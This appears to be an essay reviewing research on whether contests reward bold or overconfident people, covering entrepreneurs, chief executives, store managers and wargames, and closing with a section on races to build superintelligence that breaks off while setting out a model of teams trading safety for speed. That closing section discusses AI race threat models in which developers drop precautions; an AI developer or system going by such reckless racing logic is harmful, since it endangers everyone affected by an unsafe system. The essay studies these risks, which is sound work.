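Where results vary more, it takes much longer to recognise ability. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* describes a study of more than 25,000 companies over 45 years, in which fewer than 350 had records that could be distinguished from chance. A company needed at least ten years in the top tenth to stand out. Some of these companies may still owe their records to luck, if one early break, such as a patent, supported profits for the whole decade.

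Selection can also leave too little difference in ability for later rounds to detect. Suppose ability and luck both have a standard deviation of 1 among the first entrants, so ability accounts for half the variation in results. If earlier rounds reduce the standard deviation of ability to 0.25, ability accounts for only 6%. The finalists are all good, but which of them wins is nearly random. *A normative theory of luck* cites a 1977 study by James March and a co-author, whose data on Wisconsin school superintendents largely fitted this account. The superintendents' chances of promotion or dismissal did not seem to depend on who they were.

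A contest for a decisive advantage has few of the features that make winning informative. It happens once, so there is no second result to compare with the first, and a winner who can then prevail over all rivals faces no further independent tests. But whether the winner is likely to be reckless depends on the number of contestants and whether the careful ones refuse to gamble. In the example above, the careful contestant wins two times in three when there are only two contestants.

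### How observers misread winners

People often draw unsupported conclusions from an example of success, even when they know how it was chosen. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked participants to bet on whether a company founded by a college graduate or one founded by a dropout was more likely to become worth a billion dollars. Before betting, some participants saw five successful companies with their graduate founders, and others saw the same five with their dropout founders. Each company had founders of both kinds. Spotify, for instance, has one of each.

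The researchers told participants that there were plenty of examples of the opposite kind and made them acknowledge this. Those who saw the dropout founders were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout. Most were at least moderately confident, and many wrote explanations of why such founders succeed. People could draw the same kind of mistaken conclusion about boldness. They can't tell from a handful of stories about winners who gambled whether gambling helps, because the losers may have gambled more often.

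Observers also give too much credit for picking the winner. Naborn (2024) found that people prefer a forecaster who names the winning team over one who names the losing team but comes closer to the actual score. In a simulated tournament based on professional forecasts of American football games, forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those who had come closer to the score.

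Winners can misread themselves in the same way. In a study that Chicago Booth describes, people who guessed random events correctly tended to credit their own skill and expected to do well again. The more often they had guessed right, the riskier their next bets were. Winning must have caused their boldness, rather than the reverse, because they differed from the others only in their luck.

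## Evidence on entrepreneurs

Starting a business resembles a contest because founders put in savings and years of work that they may never recover, and a few of them earn most of the rewards. Studies of founders can test the first premise of the selection claim, that bold people enter more often. Whether bold founders then succeed more often than cautious ones is a separate question, and comparing famous founders with the general public mixes the two.

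### What new owners expect

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm. The owners rated their odds of success on a scale from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. Some 81% chose 7 in 10 or better, and 33% chose 10 in 10. The average rating was 8.1 for their own business and 5.9 for "any business like yours".

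The record of earlier businesses was worse than either figure. In the studies that Cooper and colleagues reviewed, between 50% and 71% of businesses had closed or changed hands after about five years, although a sale is not always a failure. The owners' optimism was also almost unrelated to how well prepared they were. Nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, such as education and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in the owners' estimates.

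These figures do not show that optimism led anyone to start a business. The typical owner had already been running the firm for a year, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it. Van den Steen's argument about choice also applies, since people tend to pick the venture whose chances they overrate most. In line with this, *Most New Businesses Fail, but Mine Won't…Right?* reports that among 1,185 American entrepreneurs, expectations were higher for those who saw a larger gap between the value of the opportunity and what they gave up for it.

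### Apparent overconfidence

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra's *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) shows that most people can rate themselves above average without anyone making a mistake. Suppose half of all new businesses are strong and half weak, and every strong business and 60% of the weak ones get through the first year without a crisis. Of 100 owners, 80 avoid a crisis, and 50 of those have strong businesses. Each of the 80 can correctly put the chance that their business is in the better half at 62.5%. The other 20 know that their businesses are weak.

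In this example, 80% of owners believe they are probably better than average, yet beliefs are accurate on average, because 80% of owners put their chance at 62.5% and the rest put it at zero, which averages to 50%. A better test of overconfidence is therefore whether people's estimates are too high on average. The owners Cooper and colleagues surveyed seem overconfident by this test, since on average they put their own odds of success at 81% and those of similar businesses at 59%.

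Part of that difference may arise because the survey didn't include owners who had already failed, while those who responded may have counted them among "any business like yours". If 59% of all new businesses succeed and 27% have already closed, the survivors' chance of success is 59/73, or 81%. That many could have closed within a year, since 34% to 50% of businesses in the earlier studies had closed or changed hands within two years. But the absence of failed owners cannot justify the answers of the third of owners who chose 10 in 10, because they are right only if practically all of them succeed.

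The owners may also have claimed more confidence than they felt, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. They did have a lot at stake, as two-thirds had invested at least $10,000 and the typical owner worked 60 hours a week or more. But people also work hard at ventures they have doubts about, so experiments in which people bet money on their own skill are useful.

### Betting on one's own skill

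In the best-known of these experiments, Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, had groups of people decide at the same time whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of successful entrants. Anyone who stayed out kept $10. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared a profit of $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Entrants as a group therefore broke even when they exceeded the capacity by five. A random draw decided the ranking in some rounds, and a test of skill, such as a quiz, decided it in others. Participants took the test after making their entry decisions.

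In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, more people entered when the ranking depended on skill. The effect was strongest among volunteers who knew when they signed up that skill would affect their pay. They seem to have forgotten that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good at quizzes, an error that Camerer and Lovallo call reference group neglect. Participants also forecast how many people would enter each round. From these forecasts, Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the extra entrants had mostly overrated their own skill rather than underestimated how many others would enter.

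Six of their eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2018), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women and only partly replicated the result. Entrants' combined profit averaged $29.28 in the random rounds and $26.14 in the skill rounds. The difference is equivalent to about a third of one extra entrant. On average, more people could have entered in both types of round before combined profit fell to zero. Sessions that advertised for skilled people had less entry overall, although the men in them entered more often.

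In similar market experiments, Don Moore and Daylian Cain found that too many people entered when the task was easy and too few when it was difficult. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people rate themselves better than others on easy tasks and worse on hard ones.

Even where people enter contests more often when skill decides the outcome, they may not be overrating themselves. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like to bet on uncertain outcomes when the uncertainty concerns their own competence. They report an experiment that supports this explanation and found that overconfidence itself played no role.

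People also enter too often when skill matters little. In *Strategic and Natural Risk in Entrepreneurship* (Morgan, Orzen and colleagues, 2016), 270 students played 50 rounds in groups of six. In one version, each student chose between a sure 10 points and a Tullock contest for 50 points. Two risk-neutral entrants would make 12.5 points each on average, but a third would cut that to 5.6, so exactly two should enter. In the last ten rounds, an average of 2.5 students entered and made only 4.4 points each. When entrants instead split the 50 points in proportion to their stakes, which removed luck, an average of 2.1 entered and made 9.5 points each.

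A taste for risk does not explain this behaviour, because students held back when the stakes were higher. When they could choose between contests for 50 and 200 points, too few chose the larger one, even though it paid about 15 points more on average. Morgan and colleagues explain the results by a love of winning combined with loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. The pleasure of winning is fixed, so it matters most when the prize is small, while the fear of loss grows with the stakes. If founders are similar, a bigger prize would not necessarily attract more people of this kind.

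In the 50-point contest, students who had just won were also about 30% more likely to enter the next round than those who had just lost. A sample of only frequent entrants would therefore include people encouraged by earlier luck.

### Who chooses to compete

In other experiments, people choose how to be paid for a task. Niederle and Vesterlund (2007), in *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?*, had 40 men and 40 women in Pittsburgh add up two-digit numbers for five minutes. Participants could earn 50 cents per correct sum or enter a tournament that paid $2 per correct sum to anyone who beat three others' scores. Men and women did equally well at the sums, but 73% of the men and 35% of the women chose the tournament.

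The men were also more confident. When asked to guess their rank in their group of four, 75% of the men and 43% of the women guessed first. Benoît and Dubra's argument applies here too, because a person should guess first whenever it is the most likely rank, even if the chance is only one in three. But only eight of the 30 men who guessed first were right, hardly better than chance, compared with eight of the 17 women.

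Entrants scored no better than the people who stayed out. Participants who solved 11 sums or fewer had at most a 5.6% chance of winning, but 11 of the 18 men and 5 of the 17 women in this position entered. Among those who solved 14 or more and should have entered, 8 of 12 women and 3 of 12 men stayed out. Niederle and Vesterlund estimate that entering wrongly cost a person about $4 on average and staying out wrongly about $12. The women's mistakes therefore cost more in total than the men's ($132 compared with $91).

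Niederle and Vesterlund attributed 43% of the gender gap in tournament entry to a taste for competing, after adjusting for confidence and attitudes to risk and feedback. Van Veldhuizen (2017) disputes this in *Gender Differences in Tournament Choices*, arguing that measures of confidence and risk tolerance are imprecise, so adjusting for them removes too little of their influence, and what remains looks like a taste for competition.

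To avoid the problem, van Veldhuizen offered 70 men and 70 women in Berlin a lottery with the same prize as the tournament and the same chance of winning that each person believed they had. People who entered tournaments because they enjoyed competing should have found the lottery less attractive, but the gap between men and women was no smaller in the lottery. Van Veldhuizen attributes 48% of the tournament gap to confidence, 28% to attitudes to risk and 37% to the two in combination, which leaves −13% for a taste for competition. This supports the first premise, at least as an explanation of why men enter more often than women.

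Contests can attract able people as well as bold ones. In *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, Dohmen and Falk (2011) gave 360 students in Bonn a multiplication test, then let them choose between a fixed payment and pay that depended on results. For a third of them, the results-based option was a two-person tournament that paid 1,300 points to the winner and nothing to the loser. The fixed payment was 400 points, so the tournament paid more on average for anyone with more than a 31% chance of winning.

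Half of this group entered. The entrants had solved an average of 26.0 problems in the earlier test, compared with 16.4 for the others. Among equally productive students, each extra point on an 11-point scale of willingness to take risks raised the chance of entering by 8.7 percentage points. Each place higher that students ranked themselves among the 20 people in the session raised it by about 3 points, though the evidence for this was weaker. Attitudes to risk mattered mainly for students who were close to undecided about entering.

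The order of the questions leaves some doubt about the effect of risk tolerance. Students ranked themselves before choosing how to be paid, but they described their attitude to risk at the end, when they knew whether they had won. Dohmen and Falk also analysed a large German survey and found that productive and risk-tolerant workers were more likely to have jobs with performance pay.

The fixed payment may explain why ability mattered so much more in Bonn than in Pittsburgh. Able students in Bonn earned nothing extra for their ability if they took the fixed 400 points, whereas able participants in Pittsburgh could still earn more than others at the 50-cent rate. Who enters a contest therefore depends partly on what able people could earn outside it.

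### Founders compared with managers and employees

Entrepreneurs do not clearly differ from other people in how much they dislike ordinary gambles. Håkan Holm, Sonja Opper and Victor Nee compared 700 chief executives of firms in China's Yangtze delta with 200 other people in *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (2013). The two groups were equally willing to accept gambles, whether the odds were known or unknown. But the entrepreneurs were more willing to accept the uncertainty of competing with other people or trusting them.

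In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (2016), Martin Koudstaal, Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag reported a similar experiment with 2,288 entrepreneurs, managers and employees. Entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks than the other two groups did. In choices with real money, they differed only in being less loss-averse. For example, a founder and a manager might be equally willing to swap a sure $50 for an even chance of $110, but the founder would be more willing to toss a coin to win $110 or lose $100.

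Questionnaires can confuse risk aversion with loss aversion. Koudstaal and colleagues found that how people described their own attitude to risk reflected both. Founders can therefore appear in a survey to like risk when they only mind losses less. In *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs* (2018), Sari Pekkala Kerr, William Kerr and Tina Xu reviewed research since 2000 and found many disagreements, which they link to how varied entrepreneurs are. The owner of a corner shop, for example, may have little in common with the founder of a venture-backed company.

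All of these comparisons measured people who were already running businesses. Two studies used information from before people started their businesses. In *Risk Tolerance and Entrepreneurship* (2014), Hans Hvide and Georgios Panos followed about 400,000 Norwegians and treated share ownership as a sign of risk tolerance. Shareholders were about 50% more likely to start a firm later. They may also be richer or know more about business, so risk tolerance may not explain the whole difference.

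*Entrepreneurship: Cause and Consequence of Financial Optimism* (Christopher Dawson, David de Meza and colleagues, 2014) used British surveys that asked the same people each year how they expected their finances to change and, a year later, how they had changed. Employees who later became self-employed were already more overoptimistic than those who never did, and they became more optimistic still once self-employed. Optimism therefore seems to be partly a cause of entry and partly an effect, so a survey of existing founders will overstate how optimistic they were before they started their businesses.

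### A taste for long shots

Some people may enter a contest with poor odds because they like a small chance of a huge prize. A 10% chance of winning $100,000 has an average payoff of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000. A gamble with a 90% chance of winning $20,000 and a 10% chance of losing $80,000 has the same average and standard deviation, but many people who dislike risk would prefer the first gamble. Economists call the first gamble positively skewed because its rare extreme outcome is a good one.

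Grove, Jetter and Papps (2018), in *Career Lotto*, looked for this taste among teenagers trying to turn professional in tennis, where about 1% of competitors earn almost half of the prize money. They followed 7,242 male and 6,205 female players from age 13 to 30, and used each player's ranking to estimate the range of prize money that someone of that rank and age could expect over a career.

Teenage players were more likely to continue if their expected earnings were high or their earnings were positively skewed, and less likely if their earnings varied widely. Without skewness, boys would have been 23% less likely to continue and girls 5% less likely. The study compared each player with the same player at other ages, so stable differences such as family wealth cannot explain the result.

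Up-to-date rankings could correct any illusions these players had about their ability, but did not show what they would eventually earn. Some may therefore have entered because they overestimated a small chance of success, not because they enjoyed taking it. In either case, Grove and colleagues' results show that people who dislike variable earnings may still enter a winner-take-all contest, so a high entry rate among people with poor odds is not by itself evidence of general risk tolerance.

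### Which founders succeed

Even if optimism makes people more likely to start businesses, successful founders may be no more optimistic than the public. Suppose everyone can earn a salary of $50,000, and people's potential business income is spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. Realists know what they would earn from a business and start one only if it is more than $50,000. Optimists overestimate their business income by $20,000, so they start a business if they would really earn more than $30,000.

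| | 100 realists | 100 optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Start a business | 50 | 70 |
| Founders' average income | $75,000 | $65,000 |
| Earn more than $90,000 from a business | 10 | 10 |

Optimists make up 58% of the founders in this example but only half of those earning more than $90,000, the same as their share of the population. The extra optimists who enter have the weakest prospects, so none of them earns that much. In the earlier example of a winner drawn from a hat, every extra bold entrant had an equal chance of winning. The first premise therefore makes bold winners more common only if the extra entrants have a real chance of winning.

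In the example, optimistic founders also earn less on average, and de Meza, Dawson and colleagues found the same in *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (2019). They used the same kind of British survey to measure people's optimism while they were still employees, then looked at the income of those who became self-employed. Founders with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism. This may be because optimists start worse businesses, as in the example, or because they run them worse. The finding doesn't support the idea that optimism helps the typical founder.

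Hvide and Panos found a similar pattern for risk tolerance in Norway. Shareholders, whom they treated as more risk-tolerant, started more firms, but those firms had about 25% lower sales and a 15% lower return on assets than other new firms. A risk-tolerant person may start a business that a cautious person would reject as not worth the risk. If so, risk tolerance would lower the average quality of new firms without making any given firm worse.

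Using German survey data, Marco Caliendo, Frank Fossen and Alexander Kritikos found in *The Impact of Risk Attitudes on Entrepreneurial Survival* (2010) that people with a moderate willingness to take risks stayed self-employed longer than those with a very low or very high one. This is evidence against the fourth premise, that the reckless are not eliminated before the end. However, a founder can stay in business without winning, and one who closes a firm to take a better job has not necessarily failed.

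Studies of average earnings and survival may also miss the few founders who win very large prizes. *Smart and Illicit* (2017), by Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein, comes closer to this group by separating Americans who ran incorporated businesses from other self-employed people. The owners of incorporated businesses typically earned more than comparable employees. As teenagers, they had scored higher on aptitude tests and been more likely to do illicit things, such as using drugs or stealing. Breaking rules is not quite the same as tolerating risk, and most of these owners did not found giant companies. Even so, the findings suggest that boldness may raise earnings when combined with ability.

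Evidence from the largest successes is harder to interpret because the failures are usually unobserved. Suppose 100 bold and 100 cautious founders each start a company. Twenty of the bold founders' companies survive and are worth $5 million each, while 60 of the cautious founders' survive and are worth $2 million each. Among the survivors, the bold founders' companies are worth two and a half times as much. If failures are counted as worthless, however, the average value is $1 million for the bold founders' companies and $1.2 million for the cautious founders'.

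An investor who wants one very valuable company might still prefer the bold founders here, since only they build companies worth $5 million. But the survivors' advice would mislead a young person choosing how to run a business. Grove and colleagues make the same point about novelists who urge others never to give up, when publishers accept about one in 15,000 fiction manuscripts.

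## Evidence on chief executives, managers and war leaders

Chief executives have usually beaten several rivals to the job, so they are useful for testing the second premise, that bold contestants win more often than equally able rivals, and the fifth, that winners were bold before they won and remain bold afterwards. However, most studies compare overconfident chief executives with other chief executives, who have also won. These studies show how overconfidence affects a company, but not whether it helps people become chief executives.

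### Options held too long

Few chief executives take psychological tests for researchers, so Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, inferred executives' confidence from how they handled their own money. The study covers 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994.

Companies pay executives partly in stock options. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, typically for ten years. If that price is $30 and the share trades at $60, an executive who exercises the option and sells the share makes $30. An investor with a varied portfolio might wait for a higher price, but a chief executive has more reason to take the money, because their salary, reputation and much of their wealth already depend on the same company. A chief executive who keeps waiting is probably very sure that the price will rise.

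Malmendier and Tate used three rules to identify overconfidence.

| Measure | What counts as overconfidence | Chief executives who met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Holder 67 | At least twice leaving an option untouched through its fifth year, with the share price more than 67% above the fixed price | 58 of 113 |
| Longholder | Keeping an option until its last year | 85 of 661 |
| Net Buyer | Buying the company's shares in more years than selling them, over the first five years of data | 97 of 158 |

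The proportion of chief executives who count as overconfident ranges from 13% to 61%, depending on the rule and on who was eligible. These figures cannot show that chief executives are more overconfident than other people, because they cover only chief executives. The measures also overlap less than one would expect if they captured a single trait. Holder 67 correlates at 0.25 with Longholder but only 0.06 with Net Buyer.

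Inside information does not seem to explain why executives kept their options, since it should have made waiting profitable. On average, those who passed the Holder 67 threshold gained little or nothing compared with exercising in the fifth year and buying the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They beat the index only 46% of the time. Waiting also postpones tax, but that does not explain why some executives bought more shares. The Longholders were not simply inattentive either, since more than 68% of them made other transactions in the two years before the option's last year.

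Risk tolerance is harder to rule out. An executive who doesn't mind risk has less reason to exercise options early, even if their beliefs about the share price are accurate. Malmendier and Tate reply that only someone who actively likes risk would keep buying shares in a company they already depend on so heavily. They add that risk-tolerant executives should be more willing to borrow, which would make their investment depend less on the company's cash, but the study found that late exercisers' investment depended on it more. Both arguments are indirect, because the study did not measure beliefs and preferences separately. Late exercise is therefore better evidence of general boldness than of overconfidence.

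### Investment and acquisitions

In theory, overconfident chief executives invest too much when they have cash and less when they have to raise money by selling shares. Suppose investors correctly value a company's existing business at $1,000 million and a new project, which costs $100 million, at $95 million. The chief executive thinks the business is worth $1,200 million and the project $115 million. If the company has the cash, the chief executive goes ahead and the shareholders lose $5 million. If it has to sell new shares, the buyers will want about 9.1% of the company in return for $100 million. The chief executive thinks that stake is worth about $120 million, more than the $115 million project, and so abandons the project.

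The evidence fits this account. Malmendier and Tate found that Holder 67 chief executives increased investment by about 23 cents more with each extra dollar of cash flow than others who had had the same chance to exercise early. The difference was just as large for those who had lost money on at least one option by waiting, which is further evidence that inside information doesn't explain why they held their options. For Longholders, the difference was 50 cents in the fifth of companies that depended most on selling shares, and statistically insignificant in the rest.

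The Net Buyer results are relevant to the fifth premise. Malmendier and Tate identified these chief executives by their share purchases in the first five years of data and examined their companies' investment only in later years. The difference persisted, so whatever the measure captures lasts for years after promotion.

Overconfident chief executives also buy more companies. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who makes acquisitions?*, found that their odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher than those of other chief executives. If other chief executives have a 10% chance of making one in a given year, overconfident ones have a chance of about 15%. The effect was largest for deals that took the company into a different line of business and needed no outside money. When an overconfident chief executive announced a deal, the buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.90%, compared with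 0.12% for the others. Investors evidently thought worse of the overconfident chief executives' deals, although these price changes measure only their opinion on the day.

### Overconfidence and ability

Chief executives who hold their options too long ("Longholders") may also be less able. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) uses four-hour interviews that the consulting firm ghSMART conducted with more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs. The interviewers graded each candidate on characteristics such as analytical skill and openness to criticism. After the interview, 67 of the candidates ran public companies, and about a third of these had also run one before it. Nine of the 67 were Longholders.

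The Longholders had lower scores for general ability, a measure that combines all the grades. They were less analytical, less organised, less calm under pressure and worse at listening. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that less able executives may fail to work out when to exercise an option, or may be more prone to overrate themselves. Low ability and overconfidence are still different traits, as Longholders' investment followed cash flow more closely even after the researchers adjusted for ability. The evidence is thin, because it rests on nine people and the interviewers did not rate overconfidence itself.

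The negative link between boldness and ability among chief executives may also come from the way people reach the top. Suppose there are 100 candidates, of whom 25 are able and bold, 25 able and cautious, 25 less able and bold, and 25 less able and cautious. Boldness and ability are unrelated in this group. If either trait is enough to win a top job, everyone gets one except the 25 who are less able and cautious. All the cautious winners are then able, but only half of the bold ones are. If the second premise is true, we would therefore expect a negative link among chief executives, although the link doesn't prove the premise.

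Promotion contests appear to reward ability as well as any boldness. Kaplan and colleagues describe earlier work by Kaplan and Sørensen on candidates whom ghSMART had interviewed for jobs other than chief executive. Their scores helped to predict which of them later became chief executives, which is a comparison of winners with losers. Candidates for the top job also scored higher on general ability than candidates for chief financial officer, and were more charismatic.

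### Who wins promotion

Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014) provide the most direct test of the second premise in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*. They examined about 1,900 internal promotions to chief executive at American companies between 1994 and 2011, and compared each winner with the colleagues the board passed over. They measured an executive's confidence by how far the share price had risen above the exercise price of options that the executive could have exercised but had kept.

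With about four candidates for each job, an average candidate has a 25% chance of getting it. An executive whose confidence was one standard deviation higher had a nearly 30% chance, after adjustment for pay, position and other characteristics. This modest advantage could compound over a career. Someone with a 30% chance in each of five such contests is about two and a half times as likely to win all five as someone with a 25% chance.

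The measure is rougher than the one for chief executives, since two equally confident colleagues can score differently if one received options in a year when the shares were cheap. An executive who expects the top job may also hold on to options because they have good reason to trust their own leadership of the company. The study adjusts for ability only through signs of it, such as pay. It is therefore better evidence that executives are bold before getting the top job than that bold executives beat equally able rivals to it.

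When Banerjee and colleagues allowed for a curved relationship between confidence and promotion, they found signs that the chance of promotion fell again at the highest levels of confidence. This matches the tournament model described earlier, which Santos-Pinto (2022) applies to promotions in *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted?*.

*Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* reports that overconfident executives were more likely to win promotion at companies whose directors were busy with other duties or hard to remove. Confident executives take more risks, and an inattentive board may mistake their lucky results for ability.

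Other boards may want a bold leader. Banerjee and colleagues found that slow-growing, low-risk companies favoured confident candidates, perhaps to change their strategy. On average, appointing a confident candidate made no significant difference to a company's value, but large and low-risk companies gained value. Companies that had made many acquisitions also favoured confident candidates. Part of the link Malmendier and Tate found between confidence and acquisitions may therefore exist because companies that want to make deals choose confident people to run them.

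### When overconfidence benefits a company

The best evidence that companies can benefit from overconfidence concerns innovation. Galasso and Simcoe (2011), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, applied Malmendier and Tate's measure to large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies with overconfident chief executives produced more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and the difference was larger in more competitive industries. The pattern also appeared within the same company under different chief executives, so permanent differences between companies do not fully explain it.

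Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found much the same for 1993 to 2003. Overconfident chief executives spent more on research and got more patents and citations for a given amount of spending, but only in innovative industries. Their companies' share prices were also more volatile. According to Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023), in *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?*, overconfident chief executives of American high-tech companies achieved far more breakthrough innovation if their boards had both expertise and power than if the boards lacked either.

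Whether overconfidence improves a company's overall performance is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues note that Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh found higher profits and share returns under overconfident chief executives, but warn that the option measure favours this result. Suppose two chief executives are equally overconfident, and one company's shares double while the other's halve. Only the first has a valuable option to keep and can therefore count as overconfident, so the measure tends to miss overconfident people who failed. Banerjee and colleagues' comparison of candidates largely avoids this problem, because candidates within the same company have the same share price. Kowalzick, Ahrens and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits*, still describe the evidence on performance as inconclusive.

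Boards seem to prefer moderately optimistic chief executives. Campbell and co-authors (2011), in *CEO optimism and forced turnover*, found that boards were more likely to dismiss both the least and the most optimistic chief executives than those in between, as Goel and Thakor had predicted. However, *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* cites an international study in which overconfident chief executives disproportionately had overconfident successors. One would expect boards that regarded overconfidence as a mistake to choose a different kind of successor.

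Campbell and co-authors studied what happens to chief executives after they win the job, comparing those who kept it with those who lost it. The study suggests that a winner's overconfidence does less damage when somebody can remove the winner, a check that may not exist for a winner who has permanently defeated all rivals.

### Confidence learned from success

People may also become overconfident because they have won. Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to Be Overconfident*, model a trader who doesn't know their own ability and gives themselves too much credit for success. After s correct predictions in t attempts, the trader reckons the odds of being skilled as

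initial odds × (γH / L)ˢ × ((1 − H) / (1 − L))ᵗ⁻ˢ

where H and L are the chances that a skilled and an unskilled trader predict correctly. An unbiased trader has γ = 1, and a larger γ means taking too much credit for each success.

Suppose skilled traders are right 70% of the time and unskilled ones 50%, the initial odds are even, and γ is 1.1. The table shows what traders who are right exactly half the time would conclude.

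| Predictions made | Unbiased belief that one is skilled | Biased belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 48% |
| 10 | 29% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 2% |

Traders' overconfidence grows at first and then disappears, once they have enough experience to outweigh their tendency to take too much credit for success. Gervais and Odean therefore predict that traders are most overconfident fairly early in their careers. A trader who has never been right has no success to take credit for and so is not overconfident. Success is still a sign of ability in this model, but it can also make a trader so aggressive that their prospects are worse than those of a less successful trader.

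A chief executive might make only a handful of acquisitions in a career, and other events often obscure how those turned out. Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, followed chief executives through successive deals. On average, the buyer's share price did not move when a chief executive announced a first acquisition, but fell for later ones. Chief executives were more likely to buy again if their previous deals had gone well, yet earlier success did not make the later deals any better. They also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before the first.

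Billett and Qian conclude that success had made these executives overconfident. Later deals may have been worse simply because the best targets were bought first, but that would not explain why the executives put more of their own money at risk. The study compares the same executives at different times, so it can't show whether they were already bolder than the rivals they had beaten. Together with Banerjee and colleagues' results, it suggests that executives who reach the top tend to be confident beforehand, and that success there can make them more so.

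Lyons, McKay and Reifler (2020) found that high-status lobbyists are the most likely to overrate their success. Overrating themselves may have helped these lobbyists rise, or high status may have led them to overrate themselves. Here too, comparing lobbyists who already differ in status cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Store managers who compete every quarter

If experience corrects overconfidence, it should do so where people compete often and see the results. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023) studied about 230 managers of a chain of food and drink shops. The company ranks its managers every quarter, sends them the full ranking and pays them bonuses accordingly. The median bonus is about 22% of the quarter's base salary.

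Huffman and colleagues offered managers about $22 for correctly predicting which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in. A third of the managers chose the top fifth. That does not prove that anyone made a mistake, so the researchers compared the predictions with a statistical forecast based on each manager's last eight results. Of the 77 managers with a long enough record, 48% predicted a better result than the forecast and 21% predicted a worse one.

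Managers with at least two years in the job were no more accurate than newer ones, and both groups named the right fifth just over 35% of the time. One reason may be that managers misremember how they did. Huffman and colleagues also paid them to recall where they had placed in a ranking they received about two months earlier. The top performers remembered accurately, while the others made substantial errors, mostly in their own favour. Managers who remembered their rank as better than it was were also more likely to make overconfident predictions.

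This study includes both winners and losers, and it gives no sign that overconfidence helped anyone win. The overconfident managers performed about as well as the others. They hired fewer assistant managers and, in an experiment, gave employees less discretion. They were about as likely as the others to stay with the company, so the contest was not eliminating them.

However, the measure is poorly suited to detecting overconfidence in the best managers, because those whose records point to the top fifth cannot predict anything higher. Managers whose records point to the bottom fifth can err only by predicting too high a position, and 71% of them did. The results show that people can remain overconfident even after losing repeatedly.

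### Wars in the laboratory and on the computer

*Overconfidence in wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues, reports an experiment in which each player led an imaginary country in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Beforehand, the players predicted how they would rank among 200 participants. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100. Players who later started wars had predicted an average rank of 60, and those who avoided war had predicted 75. Men were more overconfident than women, but testosterone levels did not predict confidence within either sex.

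The players who expected to do best tended to do worst. This is direct evidence against the second premise, because the researchers recorded confidence before the game and then compared good results with bad ones, but it concerns typical results. If attacking makes results more variable, attackers can do worse on average and the overall winner can still be an attacker, as happened with the reckless contestants in earlier examples. The players were also not real leaders, and losing a war had very little effect on them.

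*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) simulates states with different levels of confidence that attack their neighbours and take their resources. Overconfident states came to predominate over unbiased and underconfident ones because they attempted more conquests and so accumulated more resources, which made later conquests easier. They were also more likely to join in attacks on a weak state, which then had to divide its defences.

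The third advantage depends on how cautious the rule for attacking is. Suppose states attack only when they believe they are at least twice as strong as a neighbour. An unbiased state that is 1.8 times as strong does not attack, although it would probably win. A state that overrates its own strength by 20% sees a ratio of 2.16 and attacks. If the rule required only equal strength, the same bias would lead a state into wars against stronger neighbours. Overconfidence helps here by offsetting excessive caution, much as it does in Johnson and colleagues' simulated wars when attackers require overwhelming superiority. As in Johnson and Fowler's model, the advantage does not require a false belief, since an unbiased state could adopt a less cautious rule.

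## Races for a decisive technological advantage

In the summer of 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write that the physicist Edward Teller urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team showed that such a fire was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test explosion in 1945. The project went ahead partly because the Americans did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb.

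In a race for a decisive advantage, unlike in most contests, the prize is very large, few contestants can afford to compete, there is no second round, and an accident may harm everyone. The other entrants at the Rainhill Trials could still have won if one locomotive had exploded, but if an American atomic bomb had ignited the atmosphere, Germany would have burned too. Because there is only one race, reckless contestants have only one chance to fail, whereas a long series of contests would gradually ruin them.

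*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the selection claim to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It warns that those "prepared to throw safety out the window" may build it first. But a cautious team may drop precautions if it fears its rivals enough, so we need to know whether such a race favors teams that are already reckless or makes every team act recklessly.

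### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
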